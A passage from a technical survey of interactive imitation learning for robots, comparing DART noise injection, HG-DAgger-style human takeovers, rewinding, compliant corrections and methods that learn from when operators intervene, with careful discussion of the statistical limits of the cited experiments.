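The same paper tested DART with people. A Toyota household robot had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries out of the way, guided by images from its camera. A run succeeded if the robot could identify the bottle and had a clear path to it. The robot then grasped the bottle using a pre-planned motion.

Four operators with some robotics experience took part. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, from which the computer estimated the error covariance. Each then gave 30 more under each of three conditions, in varying order: no noise, noise with three times the estimated covariance, and noise with six times. Every policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 plus the 30 from one condition. The person who judged the test runs didn't know which policy was controlling the robot.

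| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no noise | 49% |
| DART, three times the estimated covariance | 79% |
| DART, six times the estimated covariance | 72% |

The gain over behaviour cloning is large, but it comes from four people and one task. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the operators. The evidence for this is weak, because each policy had only 20 test runs and the difference between 79% and 72% is five or six runs out of 80.

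The operators didn't try DAgger or takeovers, so the study can't show whether 40 noisy demonstrations are more useful than the same effort spent on labels or takeovers. DART matched DAgger in simulation, but that doesn't settle the question for people, because the demonstrator there was a program, whose output is equally good whether it is labelling the learner's run or correcting for noise.

### Operators who have to fight the noise

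*Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how noise affects the demonstrators themselves. The study had three operators control a robot arm on three delicate tasks, and compared clean demonstrations with those made under two kinds of disturbance. The first was random noise of a fixed size, equal in every direction of movement, so it tests DART's general idea but not its way of choosing the noise. The second came from a small program that learned, during the collection, to adjust the operator's commands.

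The policies trained by behaviour cloning had these success rates:

| Task | Clean | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Pushing a USB-C cable through a tight hole | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Pulling a keycap off a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The gains from random noise are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Even the 11-point gain on the cable task is about one standard error. Random noise lowered success on the keycap task from 81% to 67% when the policy also used a learned estimate of each action's value to choose among four candidate actions.

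Random noise also made the cube task harder for the operators, whose own success rate fell from 57.7% to 45.3%. The noise moved the gripper by at most about 1.5 mm along each axis per command, but a misalignment of a few millimetres is enough to topple the cubes. On the other two tasks, the operators succeeded at least 94% of the time with or without disturbances.

Early trials also showed that people couldn't react effectively if the disturbance changed direction too often, so Li and colleagues kept each disturbance constant for half a second. DART's formulas assume a new disturbance at every time step, which suits a program better than a person.

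The learned disturbance worked better, for reasons that are hard to separate. The program's objective was to help the operator succeed. At first it pushed the robot into awkward positions instead, but by the end the operators succeeded more often with it than without it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better demonstrations rather than from more recoveries. However, the timing of the corrections favours recoveries as the explanation. On the cube task, most corrections came while the operator was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen. With random noise, many came while the arm was moving away afterwards. DART uses the same covariance throughout a run, so it could also produce many corrections at times when failures are rare.

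Li and colleagues argue that their method is better than waiting for the robot to fail and then taking over, but they didn't include takeovers or DAgger in the experiment.

### Other ways the noise can go wrong

If α was a bad guess, the operator has to demonstrate again with different noise. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) cites this as a reason to add noise to takeovers after they are recorded rather than during the demonstration.

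DART also makes a policy follow the demonstrations more closely, including the poor ones. *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated excavator that had to clear a layer of soil. The expert was a program that sometimes dug to the right depth and sometimes too shallowly. The policy trained with DART dug reliably, but too shallowly. To correct this, the researchers gave the more successful demonstrations more weight, both in training the policy and in estimating the noise.

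*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) criticises DART for assuming that each state has a single best action, when several may be equally good. If the operator passes an obstacle on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, DART treats the difference as an error and increases the noise, although neither route is a mistake.

Some methods try to get the benefit of noise without disturbing the operator. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), for example, describes a method that learns which observations and actions go together in existing demonstrations, then uses this to generate new pairs.

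### When clean demonstrations cannot be enough

Theoretical work from 2025 gives a stronger reason to disturb demonstrations when actions are continuous, based on two kinds of stability. A robot system is stable without feedback if the gap between two runs that start slightly apart shrinks exponentially when both receive the same commands. It is stable under the expert's control if the gap shrinks exponentially when the expert responds to each state. Both kinds also require the effect of a single changed command to fade exponentially. An upright pole is unstable without feedback, but a skilled operator may be able to keep it balanced.

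Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems that are stable in both senses but where simple policies still fail. Supervised learning can reduce the error on the expert's states to some small ε. But for any method that returns a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of randomness in its actions, there is a problem in the family where the error during a run of T steps is at least about 1.05^T × ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200.

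The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Suppose the robot has a small error in a direction the demonstrations never show, and let a be how strongly the policy reacts to it. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the error by 1.125 + a in the first system and by a − 0.969 in the second. The first expert uses a = −1.125 and the second uses a = 0.969, so each removes the error in one step. A policy that copies the wrong expert roughly doubles the error at every step. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.08, still makes the error grow by 4.7% per step in either system, or nearly a hundredfold over 100 steps.

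Both systems settle by themselves, so a policy that did nothing would be safe. But it wouldn't match the expert in the situations the demonstrations show. Matching the expert there removes an effect that would have damped the error in the first system. If the learner knew how the robot responds to commands, it could rule out the policies that cause instability.

In simulations of such a system, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell as training continued, but its error rose when the policy was run. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies.

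Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system may be unstable without feedback, the error of any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can grow like 2^T, given enough dimensions. This holds even for policies with memory or elaborate randomness. The result doesn't apply to DAgger, because it queries the expert during training, or to DART, because its noise changes the demonstrations.

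### Chunks for stable systems, noise for unstable ones

Action chunks help in systems that are stable without feedback because the policy can't react to its own errors during a chunk, and so can't amplify them, while the system's stability makes the errors shrink. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error during a run is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks must exceed a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the stability. The theorem also assumes that the policy would stabilise some model of the robot, even an inaccurate one.

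This guarantee requires the policy to execute the chunk, so it doesn't hold if the policy predicts 16 actions but observes again after the first. In a simulated tool-hanging task with a trained policy as the expert, executing somewhat longer chunks raised success sharply, but executing very long ones lowered it again.

Many robot arms roughly meet the stability condition because the policy only sets where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. Half-Cheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely degraded its performance.

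For systems that may be unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues turn to noise. They assume that the system is stable under the expert's control, and that the robot's response and the policies are smooth. Their recipe is simpler than DART's: half the demonstrations are clean, and the other half have noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions. All the data can come from a single round, before any policy exists. Leaving out constants, they prove that

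squared error during a run ≤ (T / σ²) × squared error on the demonstrations

where σ is the size of the noise. If the error on the demonstrations stays the same, doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter, as long as σ stays below a limit that depends on the smoothness.

The noise doesn't need a special shape because it enters the system through the same controls as the policy's errors. If the robot amplifies errors in some direction, it also amplifies the noise in that direction, so the demonstrations contain the most data where errors would grow fastest. This fits the earlier finding that randomly shaped noise worked as well as DART's.

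The clean half of the demonstrations also matters. Suppose the expert can bring a robot to its target in one step and then hold it there. With noise in many dimensions at once, the robot almost never lands very close to the target, so the noisy demonstrations don't show what to do there. A policy could match them perfectly and still drift off the target, a mistake that one clean demonstration would reveal.

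In simulation, with programs as experts, this recipe matched DAgger and DART on Half-Cheetah and was more reliable on Humanoid. In the 2017 tests, by contrast, noise of equal size in every control did badly, probably because it was much stronger. On Half-Cheetah its standard deviation was 1 in each control, compared with about 0.4 for the largest noise that Zhang and colleagues tried. Somebody still has to choose the size of the noise, as with α. Zhang and colleagues tested several sizes, and on Humanoid they limited the noise according to how much it shortened the expert's runs by making the humanoid fall.

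The results make different assumptions about stability:

| Method | Without feedback | Under the expert's control | Error during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations, simple smooth policy | Stable | Stable | Can grow like 1.05^T |
| Clean demonstrations, any policy | May be unstable | Stable | Can grow like 2^T |
| Naturally well-spread demonstrations | May be unstable | Stable | At most linear growth in T |
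| Clean demonstrations, action chunks | Stable | Stable | No growth with T |
| Half clean, half noisy demonstrations | May be unstable | Stable | At most linear growth in T (squared error) |

All five rows assume that the expert follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. A person reacts late and may overcorrect, so a robot that is stable with a calm operator may not be stable when the operator is correcting for the noise. The theory therefore doesn't show how much noise a human demonstrator can handle.

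Chunks and noise can also interfere with each other. In a noisy demonstration, the later actions of a long chunk include reactions to disturbances that happened after the chunk began. The policy then has to fit actions it couldn't have predicted, which Zhang and colleagues warn can turn useful variety into uncertainty.

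## Human takeover: HG-DAgger and how corrections are recorded

DAgger gives the operator little or no control while they label, and in DART a computer generates the mistakes. HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) avoids both problems, but it records no data while the policy is driving.

### The algorithm

Kelly and colleagues start with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations, then repeat five steps:

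1. The policy drives while the operator watches.
2. The operator takes control on judging that the car has entered an unsafe state.
3. The operator steers back to a safe and stable state, while the computer records each observation and the operator's action.
4. The operator returns control, and the policy drives on.
5. After several runs, the computer adds the recorded steps to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.

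The states the operator considers safe form the permitted set, P. The gating function g(x) is 0 if the state x is in P and 1 if it isn't. At time t the car executes

action = g(x_t) × π_H(x_t) + (1 − g(x_t)) × π_N(o_t)

where π_H is the operator, π_N is the current policy, and o_t is the part of the state that the policy observes. Because g is always 0 or 1, the two never share control. In DAgger, a coin toss with probability β takes the place of g. The data from round i are

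D_i = {(o_t, π_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1}

The operator sees x_t, but the policy receives only the list of numbers o_t. If the operator reacts to something missing from o_t, the policy can't learn when to do the same.

P exists only in the operator's judgement, so two operators may have different permitted sets, and one operator's set may change as they come to trust the robot. The equation also simplifies the procedure, because it returns control as soon as the car re-enters P, whereas a real operator keeps control until the car is stable.

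Kelly and colleagues wanted the operator to have uninterrupted control because people rely on feeling how a vehicle responds. Pilots who sense that a control system is altering their inputs often respond more strongly, and their overcorrections can make the aircraft oscillate. Switching between two controllers can also cause instability, even if each is stable alone.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for the policy's "doubt", a measure of uncertainty that can help predict where the trained policy will fail.

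### Which states get a label

Suppose a system records ten steps a second, and the policy turns too late around a parked car. In a 20-second run, DAgger in its simplest form and HG-DAgger would collect these labels:

| Time | What happens | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | The policy drives well | 100 | 0 |
| 10–11.5 s | The policy fails to turn, and the operator hasn't yet reacted | 15 | 0 |
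| 11.5–14 s | With DAgger the policy continues; with HG-DAgger the operator steers back | 25 | 25 |
| 14–20 s | The policy drives on, if the car hasn't crashed | 60 | 0 |

The most important difference is in the second row. DAgger records 15 labels that train the policy to turn earlier. HG-DAgger trains the policy to recover, but adds no new labels for the states where the trouble began. The original demonstrations may cover similar states, and the network may generalise from them. Otherwise the policy can repeat the mistake and then correct it, which may lead to oscillation after many corrections.

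The missing labels may be less useful than their number suggests, though, because they come from the moments when live labelling is hardest, as the drone pilot found when the drone veered towards a tree. HG-DAgger gives up some poor labels to record better ones a second or two later, once the human has taken control.

HG-DAgger also loses DAgger's guarantee, because it has no labels for the states where the policy is in control. Kelly and colleagues don't offer another guarantee. Wang and Kantor point out the related problem that long takeovers may carry the robot far from the states the policy would reach.

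The labels also take longer to collect. In the example, HG-DAgger gets 25 labels from 20 seconds of driving. At that rate, 2,000 labels would take nearly 27 minutes, compared with 3 minutes and 20 seconds for DAgger. HG-DAgger therefore takes more of the operator's time for the same number of labels, and it collects them more slowly as the policy improves.

### The simulated driving comparison

All three methods in the driving experiment started with the same policy, trained by behavior cloning on 10,000 labels. Each then added 2,000 labels per round for five rounds, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in the last round because by then its policy could avoid the unsafe states without help.

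For DAgger, β started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, reaching 0.44 in the fifth. If the controller is chosen independently at each step, control switches at a rate of 2β(1 − β) per step, or about once every four steps in the first round and once every two in the last.

Kelly and colleagues tested each policy on the same eight arrangements of parked cars. With HG-DAgger, collisions and road departures per metre fell faster and more steadily than with the other methods. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds.

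Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that as β fell, the driver's commands took effect less often, so the steering seemed to lag. The driver may then have changed how they steered, which would have made the labels worse. This fits the overcorrections in the drone experiment, but Kelly and colleagues didn't measure label quality.

The experiment also tested DAgger only with random switching, which is probably the form that suits people least. Kelly and colleagues did not try live labelling with the policy in full control, or labelling from slowed-down video. Their result is good evidence against random switching, but weaker evidence against labelling the policy's states in general.

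### One kilometre in a real car

The team repeated the comparison with a real car, but simulated the road and the parked cars. A safety driver sat in the car while a second person, who could see the simulated scene, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals. They tested each final policy on the same five obstacle arrangements.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
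| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | About 1,028 m |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | About 980 m |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

The distances come from dividing the number of events by the reported rate per metre. That doesn't work for HG-DAgger, which had zero events and would therefore have a rate of zero over any distance. But the totals for all three methods cover the first 5,000 samples, so HG-DAgger probably also drove about a kilometre.

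Zero events in a kilometre doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each metre carries the same small probability p of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of driving n metres without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

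p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, HG-DAgger's run of 1,000 metres without a collision gives an upper limit of 0.003 collisions per metre, or three per kilometre. The result is therefore compatible with a true collision rate three times the rate observed for DAgger, which was about one per kilometre. The same holds for road departures.

The vehicle data can't show whether HG-DAgger has a lower collision rate than DAgger. If HG-DAgger's true rate were one collision per kilometre, it would still have a 37% chance of finishing a kilometre without any. DAgger had one collision in 980 metres, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.7 collisions per kilometre.

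The departure counts are a little more informative about behaviour cloning. If behaviour cloning and HG-DAgger had the same departure rate over equal distances, the chance that all six departures would come from behaviour cloning is 1 in 64. But this assumes the departures are independent, and a single flaw in a policy may cause several of them.

If HG-DAgger had driven 3 km without an event, its upper limit would have fallen to one event per kilometre. Showing that it was better than DAgger would have required more driving with both methods, and preferably several trained policies for each, because one training run may go better than another by luck.

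HG-DAgger's steering was also more like the human driver's. The distance between its distribution of steering angles and the driver's was 0.083, compared with 0.106 for DAgger and 0.117 for behaviour cloning. This suggests that HG-DAgger imitated the driver better, but doesn't establish that it drove more safely. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little vehicle data for firm statistical conclusions, and treat the results as a reason for further testing.

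### How good the operator's actions are

HG-DAgger assumes that people give better labels when they have control. Evidence from students who labelled videos of a robot arm suggests that takeover actions are better than labels given afterwards, but it doesn't show that takeover actions are good in absolute terms.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience controlling robots remotely supervised simulated robots during training on three manipulation tasks. They tended to take over when progress stalled, and their actions were often suboptimal. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of each action's long-term value. Every participant's takeovers were also less efficient than ordinary demonstrations, relative to the shortest possible solution.

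These figures are lower than one might expect from an "expert", but a takeover can be useful even if many of its steps are no better than the robot's. The operator starts from an awkward position they did not create and may need a moment to get used to the controls. Much of the later work on takeovers tries to make this adjustment easier or to move the robot to a better starting position first.

### Going back to before the mistake

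One way to recover the missing labels is to move the robot back before the operator takes over. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the operator a button that makes the robot reverse up to the last three seconds of its motion. The operator then demonstrates the correct action from there. In the parked-car example, this would put the car back where it should have turned.

Rewinding also removes something useful, since the policy no longer sees how to recover from the bad state. Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off by having a robot assemble a sandwich, with human operators. The scores are the average share of the task's steps that the robot completed after further training:

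| Correction method | Starting from 20% success | Starting from 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct takeover | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Rewind, then correct | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Direct takeover worked better for the weak policy, while rewinding worked better for the strong one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak policy first needs to learn to recover, while a strong one benefits more from clean examples that help it succeed on the first attempt. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one task.

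A fixed three-second limit may not reach the start of the mistake. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) chooses the rewind point automatically. The system measures how much the run so far differs from the closest demonstration. When it detects a failure, it returns the robot to the latest moment when this difference was at most a fifth of its current value. A person puts the objects back, and an operator then takes over. Without rewinding, the policies improved noticeably less.

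The person is necessary because rewinding the arm doesn't put back objects it has moved, such as marbles spilled from a cup. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used a five-second rewind with a pair of robot hands, but couldn't use it for a task in which a hand rotates a marker between its fingers. Nobody could restore the marker's position in the grip, so they collected no takeovers for that task.

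In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator does the rewinding. After taking over, they first steer the robot back to a familiar position, then complete the part of the task that was going wrong. The computer records both movements, so the policy learns to back out and try again as well as to do the step correctly. Returning to a familiar position may undo some progress, so by the usual standard it would be a poor demonstration. Hu and colleagues argue that it is still valuable because returning to one of many familiar positions takes less precision than finishing a delicate step.

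They also end the run after each takeover. Otherwise the policy would begin the next part of the task from a state the operator helped create, which it might never reach alone. In simulation, ending the run gave better results than letting it continue. The whole method consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style takeovers, where operators mostly pushed the task forward and rarely backed out.

### Controls that follow the robot

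Taking over a car is fairly simple because the operator can turn the wheel from wherever it is. With a robot arm, the operator's controller may be in a different position from the arm when the policy fails. If the arm jumps to match the controller, the movement can be dangerous, and the recording will contain an action that nobody intended.

Hu and colleagues avoid the jump by using only the controller's movement after the operator presses a button. This is harder with a 20-joint robot hand that copies the exact pose of the operator's fingers. Zhu and colleagues show both poses on a screen so the operator can match the robot's before taking over. The robot's hand then moves from its last command to the operator's live command over two seconds. As in DART, the computer records the operator's command during this blend, not the one the hand executes.

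*RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by putting motors in the controller, a small copy of the robot's arms that the operator holds. While the policy is in control, the motors make the copy follow the robot, so it is already in the right pose when the operator takes over. The robot then follows the copy. The motors also let the operator feel a reduced version of the forces on the robot.

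Wu and colleagues tested the system with human operators on two industrial tasks. The picking task required the robot to put aluminium beams into a bin, and the transport task also required it to drive to the bin. They compared a dataset of ordinary demonstrations with one that had the same number of runs but included takeovers in the later runs. They trained on the takeover data in two ways, by updating the policy as data arrived and by training a new one from scratch at the end.

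| Task | Total runs | Demonstrations only | Takeovers, updated policy | Takeovers, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 24 | 61.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Transport | 15 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Transport | 20 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

In a longer toy-kitchen task, takeovers raised the rate of completing all four stages from 0% to 30% with 45 runs. Operators controlled the robot for 52% of the steps, compared with 100% in the demonstrations.

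Takeovers did better in every comparison, but the tests were small. The picking test used 18 positions, so the gap between 66.7% and 77.7% is two successes. In the transport task, operators noticed which starting positions were difficult for the policy and chose those for further training. Some of the improvement may come from that choice rather than from the takeovers. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their controller with another takeover device, so the experiment is stronger evidence for takeovers than for this controller.

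They also ran a simulated version with a program as the expert. The program couldn't judge when to take over, so it intervened whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than a set amount, and the robot then executed a blend of the two actions. On a task with two arms, 20 runs gave 97% success with these interventions and 70% with demonstrations by the same program. On a simpler task with 40 runs, both reached 93%. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on the task.

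### Correcting a policy without stopping it

Even a smooth takeover replaces all of the policy's actions, including the good ones. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the policy keeps running while the operator pushes on a handle attached to the robot. The arm behaves roughly like a spring around the path the policy commands. At the stiffness used, about 1,000 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm about a centimetre off that path. The operator can feel where the policy is moving the arm and add a small correction.

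The computer records the correction and the contact forces. A small second network, the residual policy, learns to predict the correction and the force the robot should apply. The system adds the predicted correction to the original policy's movements. The original policy stays unchanged and plans once a second, while the residual policy runs 50 times a second and can react to contact.

The two tasks were flipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. Each original policy had learned from 150 demonstrations. Operators then supplied 50 correction episodes per method, and each resulting policy had 20 test runs.

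| Policy | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| With a residual policy trained on full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| With a residual policy trained on small corrections | 100% | 70% |

Small corrections therefore did better than full takeovers by 45 percentage points for the books (nine runs out of 20) and 30 points for the belt (six runs). The difference for the books is hard to attribute to chance, but the one for the belt is less certain.

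The takeovers in this test differed from those in *RoboCopilot*. The operator used the same handle, and the software made the arm go slack at the moment of takeover. Policies trained on these data sometimes made large, jerky movements. A device that matched the robot's forces might have produced better takeover data.

The result also depended on the residual policy, a network designed to learn the small corrections. When Xu and colleagues instead retrained the original policy on the old and new data together, success fell by 1.67 points on the books and rose by 5 on the belt, averaged over the methods of collecting corrections. Fine-tuning the original policy on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. Force sensing accounted for much of the residual policy's gain.

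This method can label the states the robot reaches on its own before a correction, but the labels may be wrong. On the book task, Xu and colleagues recorded steps without a push as "zero correction", including steps where the policy was already going wrong but the operator hadn't yet reacted. The policy got worse when it was trained more often on the steps just before a push, and improved when it was trained more often on the steps just after one.

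Spreading the corrections over several rounds also worked worse than collecting them all at once. With all 50 correction episodes collected in one round, the book policy succeeded every time. When the team started with 20 episodes and updated the residual policy after every ten more, the final policy always failed, and the operator had to make larger corrections as the rounds went on. DAgger's theory assumes that each round's training finds a good policy for all the data so far, but a network updated in small batches may not find one.

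### Why short takeovers may be thrown away

In HG-DAgger, even a single step of operator control gives a usable label. A policy that predicts chunks of H actions needs longer corrections, because each training example must pair an observation with the next H actions. If a takeover lasts fewer than H steps, the operator supplies only the beginning of the chunk, and the rest would come from the policy that had just failed.

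Wang and Kantor therefore discard every takeover shorter than H steps. The policy that Zhu and colleagues used predicts 32 actions at 30 per second, so under this rule a takeover would have to last at least 1.07 seconds. A longer takeover of L steps contains only L − H + 1 complete chunks, so 40 steps of operator control would give only nine training examples.

This could waste the work of a skilled operator who fixes a problem with a quick nudge, and it could encourage operators to keep control longer than necessary. The experiments by Wang and Kantor can't show how often this happens, because a planning program took over instead of a person. The problem doesn't arise when the operator finishes the whole task, as in the procedure Zhu and colleagues used. Another option would be to keep short takeovers and ignore the missing actions during training.

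Chunks also make it harder to take over in time, because the robot may carry out part of a bad movement before the operator can see what is wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a display that shows the planned movement in the robot's workspace, so the operator can intervene before it happens.

### What papers now mean by "DAgger"

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 use "DAgger" for methods in which a person takes over. Wu and colleagues call their two ways of training on takeovers "Continual DAgger" and "Batched DAgger". Zhu and colleagues call their takeover stage "DAgger". Xu and colleagues use the name for almost any process of running a policy, seeing where it fails and collecting more data, which would include recording entirely new demonstrations.

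The label hides differences in what the computer stores:

| Source | Who controls the robot during correction | What enters the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 2011 | The policy, or a random mixture | The expert's action at every step |
| Kelly and colleagues | The operator | The operator's steps during takeovers |
| Hu and colleagues | The operator | The operator's steps, and whole runs in which the policy succeeded alone |
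| Zhu and colleagues | The operator, after a rewind | The operator's commands from the takeover to the end of the task |
| Xu and colleagues | The policy, with the operator pushing | The size of the push and the contact forces |

Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that "DAgger" gave a higher success rate than the same number of ordinary demonstrations on all four tasks where they could use it. On passing a marker from one hand to the other, 50 corrections raised success from 10% to 65%, and another 50 raised it to 70%. These results support rewinding and taking over, but they don't show whether people can label actions while the policy drives, and the 2011 guarantee doesn't apply to them.

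## What the timing of a takeover tells the learner

HG-DAgger trains only on what the operator did while in control, but when the operator chose to take over is also informative. A takeover suggests that the robot's last few actions were bad, and a long stretch without one suggests that its behaviour was at least tolerable. Some methods turn this information into a reward for reinforcement learning, but supervised methods can use it too.

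In a 10-second rollout recorded at ten steps a second, the policy might control the robot for seven seconds before the operator takes over and finishes the task. HG-DAgger keeps the operator's 30 steps and discards the policy's 70.

### Imitating the robot as well as the operator

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that discarding those 70 steps does harm. A policy retrained without them may behave quite differently in the next round and make new mistakes. It may also stop reaching the states where the operator showed it what to do.

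Their method, intervention-weighted regression, stores the operator's steps in one dataset and the robot's in another. Training draws equally from both and minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where π is the policy, s_I and a_I are a state and action from a takeover, and s_R and a_R are a state and action from the robot's own control. In the example, the 30 takeover steps get as much weight as the 70 robot steps, so each counts 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as much. The rarer the takeovers, the more each step of them counts.

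Tasks that involve handling objects often have bottlenecks, like inserting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works. The extra weight relies on Mandlekar and colleagues' assumption that people take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and return control once it is through. If they do, takeovers show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them.

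In the experiments, human operators watched a video stream and steered a simulated arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations, then did three rounds of takeovers. One operator worked on threading a rod through a ring, and three worked on the coffee machine. The final success rates below are for methods that used about the same number of human-controlled steps, except for the initial policy.

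| Method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Robot and operator steps, unbalanced | 74.7% | Not reported |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the robot's steps wasn't enough by itself. The unbalanced version led HG-DAgger by 76.0% to 57.3% after the first round of threading, but had lost that lead by the third. The balanced method also reached 87.3% on threading when it trained on the rollouts collected with HG-DAgger, so most of the gain seems to come from how the method uses the data, not from better rollouts. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from each training run.

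An obvious weakness of the method is that it also imitates the robot's actions just before the takeover. If the actions in the last 1.5 seconds were bad, they make up 15% of the training examples without balancing and about 11% with it. Xu and colleagues saw that this can do harm when their book-flipping policy got worse with extra training on the steps just before a push.

### Good enough, or bad

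*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced expert intervention learning, a method that marks those steps as bad. It assumes that the operator considers certain actions in certain states "good enough", leaves the robot alone while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

The learner fits a score Q(s, a) to each action a in state s. A higher score is worse, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Given a threshold B, the rollout supplies three kinds of constraint:

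- for robot steps well before a takeover, Q(s, a) ≤ B
- for the last robot steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B
- for the operator's steps, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

Training penalises each violation by its size. With B = 0, a good-enough step with a score of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, while a bad step with the same score adds nothing. The value of B is arbitrary because the scores can shift to fit it. Unlike a value function in reinforcement learning, the score doesn't have to predict future rewards.

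DAgger's regret argument gives a similar guarantee for these penalties when they are convex. The same analysis shows that HG-DAgger, which uses only the third constraint, could learn a policy that copies every recovery perfectly but still needs the human to take over arbitrarily often.

But the guarantee covers only the penalties, not how well the learner drives. With B = 0, giving every action a score of zero incurs no penalty but doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

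In the main test with a human operator, a one-tenth-scale car learned to take a sharp right turn. It chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each planned 15 steps ahead. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 robot steps before each takeover as bad, because the car had typically been planning to enter a bad state for about that long before it got there. The operator's reaction time was much shorter than 15 steps.

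| Method | Operator steps before collisions stopped | Total steps | Jerkiness of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved with 1,680 | Not achieved with 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

HG-DAgger needed fewer operator steps than expert intervention learning, and half as many steps in total, before it stopped colliding. But it learned mostly from sharp recoveries, and its final policy weaved along the road. Expert intervention learning came much closer to the human driver's jerkiness of 0.0114. It needed the least data only in simulation, where the expert was a program that followed the assumed threshold exactly.

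### A probability instead of a threshold

People don't switch from patience to action at an exact score. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model the probability of a takeover. Their operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so compares their own preferred action with what they expect the robot to do. Here Q(s, a) is a value, so higher is better. If the operator would choose action a, then

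P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c)

The average is over the actions a′ that the operator expects from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If c = 2 and the operator's action is worth 3 more than the expected robot action, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. If it is worth only 1 more, the probability falls to Φ(−1), or about 16%. Averaging over the actions the operator might choose gives the overall probability for the state.

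The learner doesn't know Q. MILE assumes that the operator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_H(a | s) − ln π_H(a′ | s)

where π_H is the operator's policy. The policy in training stands in for π_H, and a second network learns what the operator expects from the robot. Training gives equal weight to predicting whether the operator was in control at each step and to reproducing the operator's actions. A step without a takeover can therefore change the policy even though nobody labelled it. It pushes the policy away from rating its own choice far above what the operator expected the robot to do.

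In a test with a real arm and a human operator, the robot had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three rollouts each, while HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and a similar weighting method called Sirius improved little.

That comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage. The initial policy was trained on 120 demonstrations, but later training used only rollouts with takeovers. HG-DAgger normally keeps the demonstrations in its training data. In a simulated drawer-opening task, giving the imitation methods some expert demonstrations made them competitive with MILE. The simulated experts also timed their takeovers by MILE's formula, which should suit MILE best.

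Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the formula with ten people on the block task. The participants weren't told how often to take over, and did so 30–40% of the time. The model predicted takeovers better than always guessing "no takeover", and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The researchers tuned c for each task rather than measuring anyone's effort. Its value ranged from 3 for a simulated lunar lander to 150 for pressing a button, partly because the log-probabilities have different scales across tasks.

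### Timing as a clue to the goal

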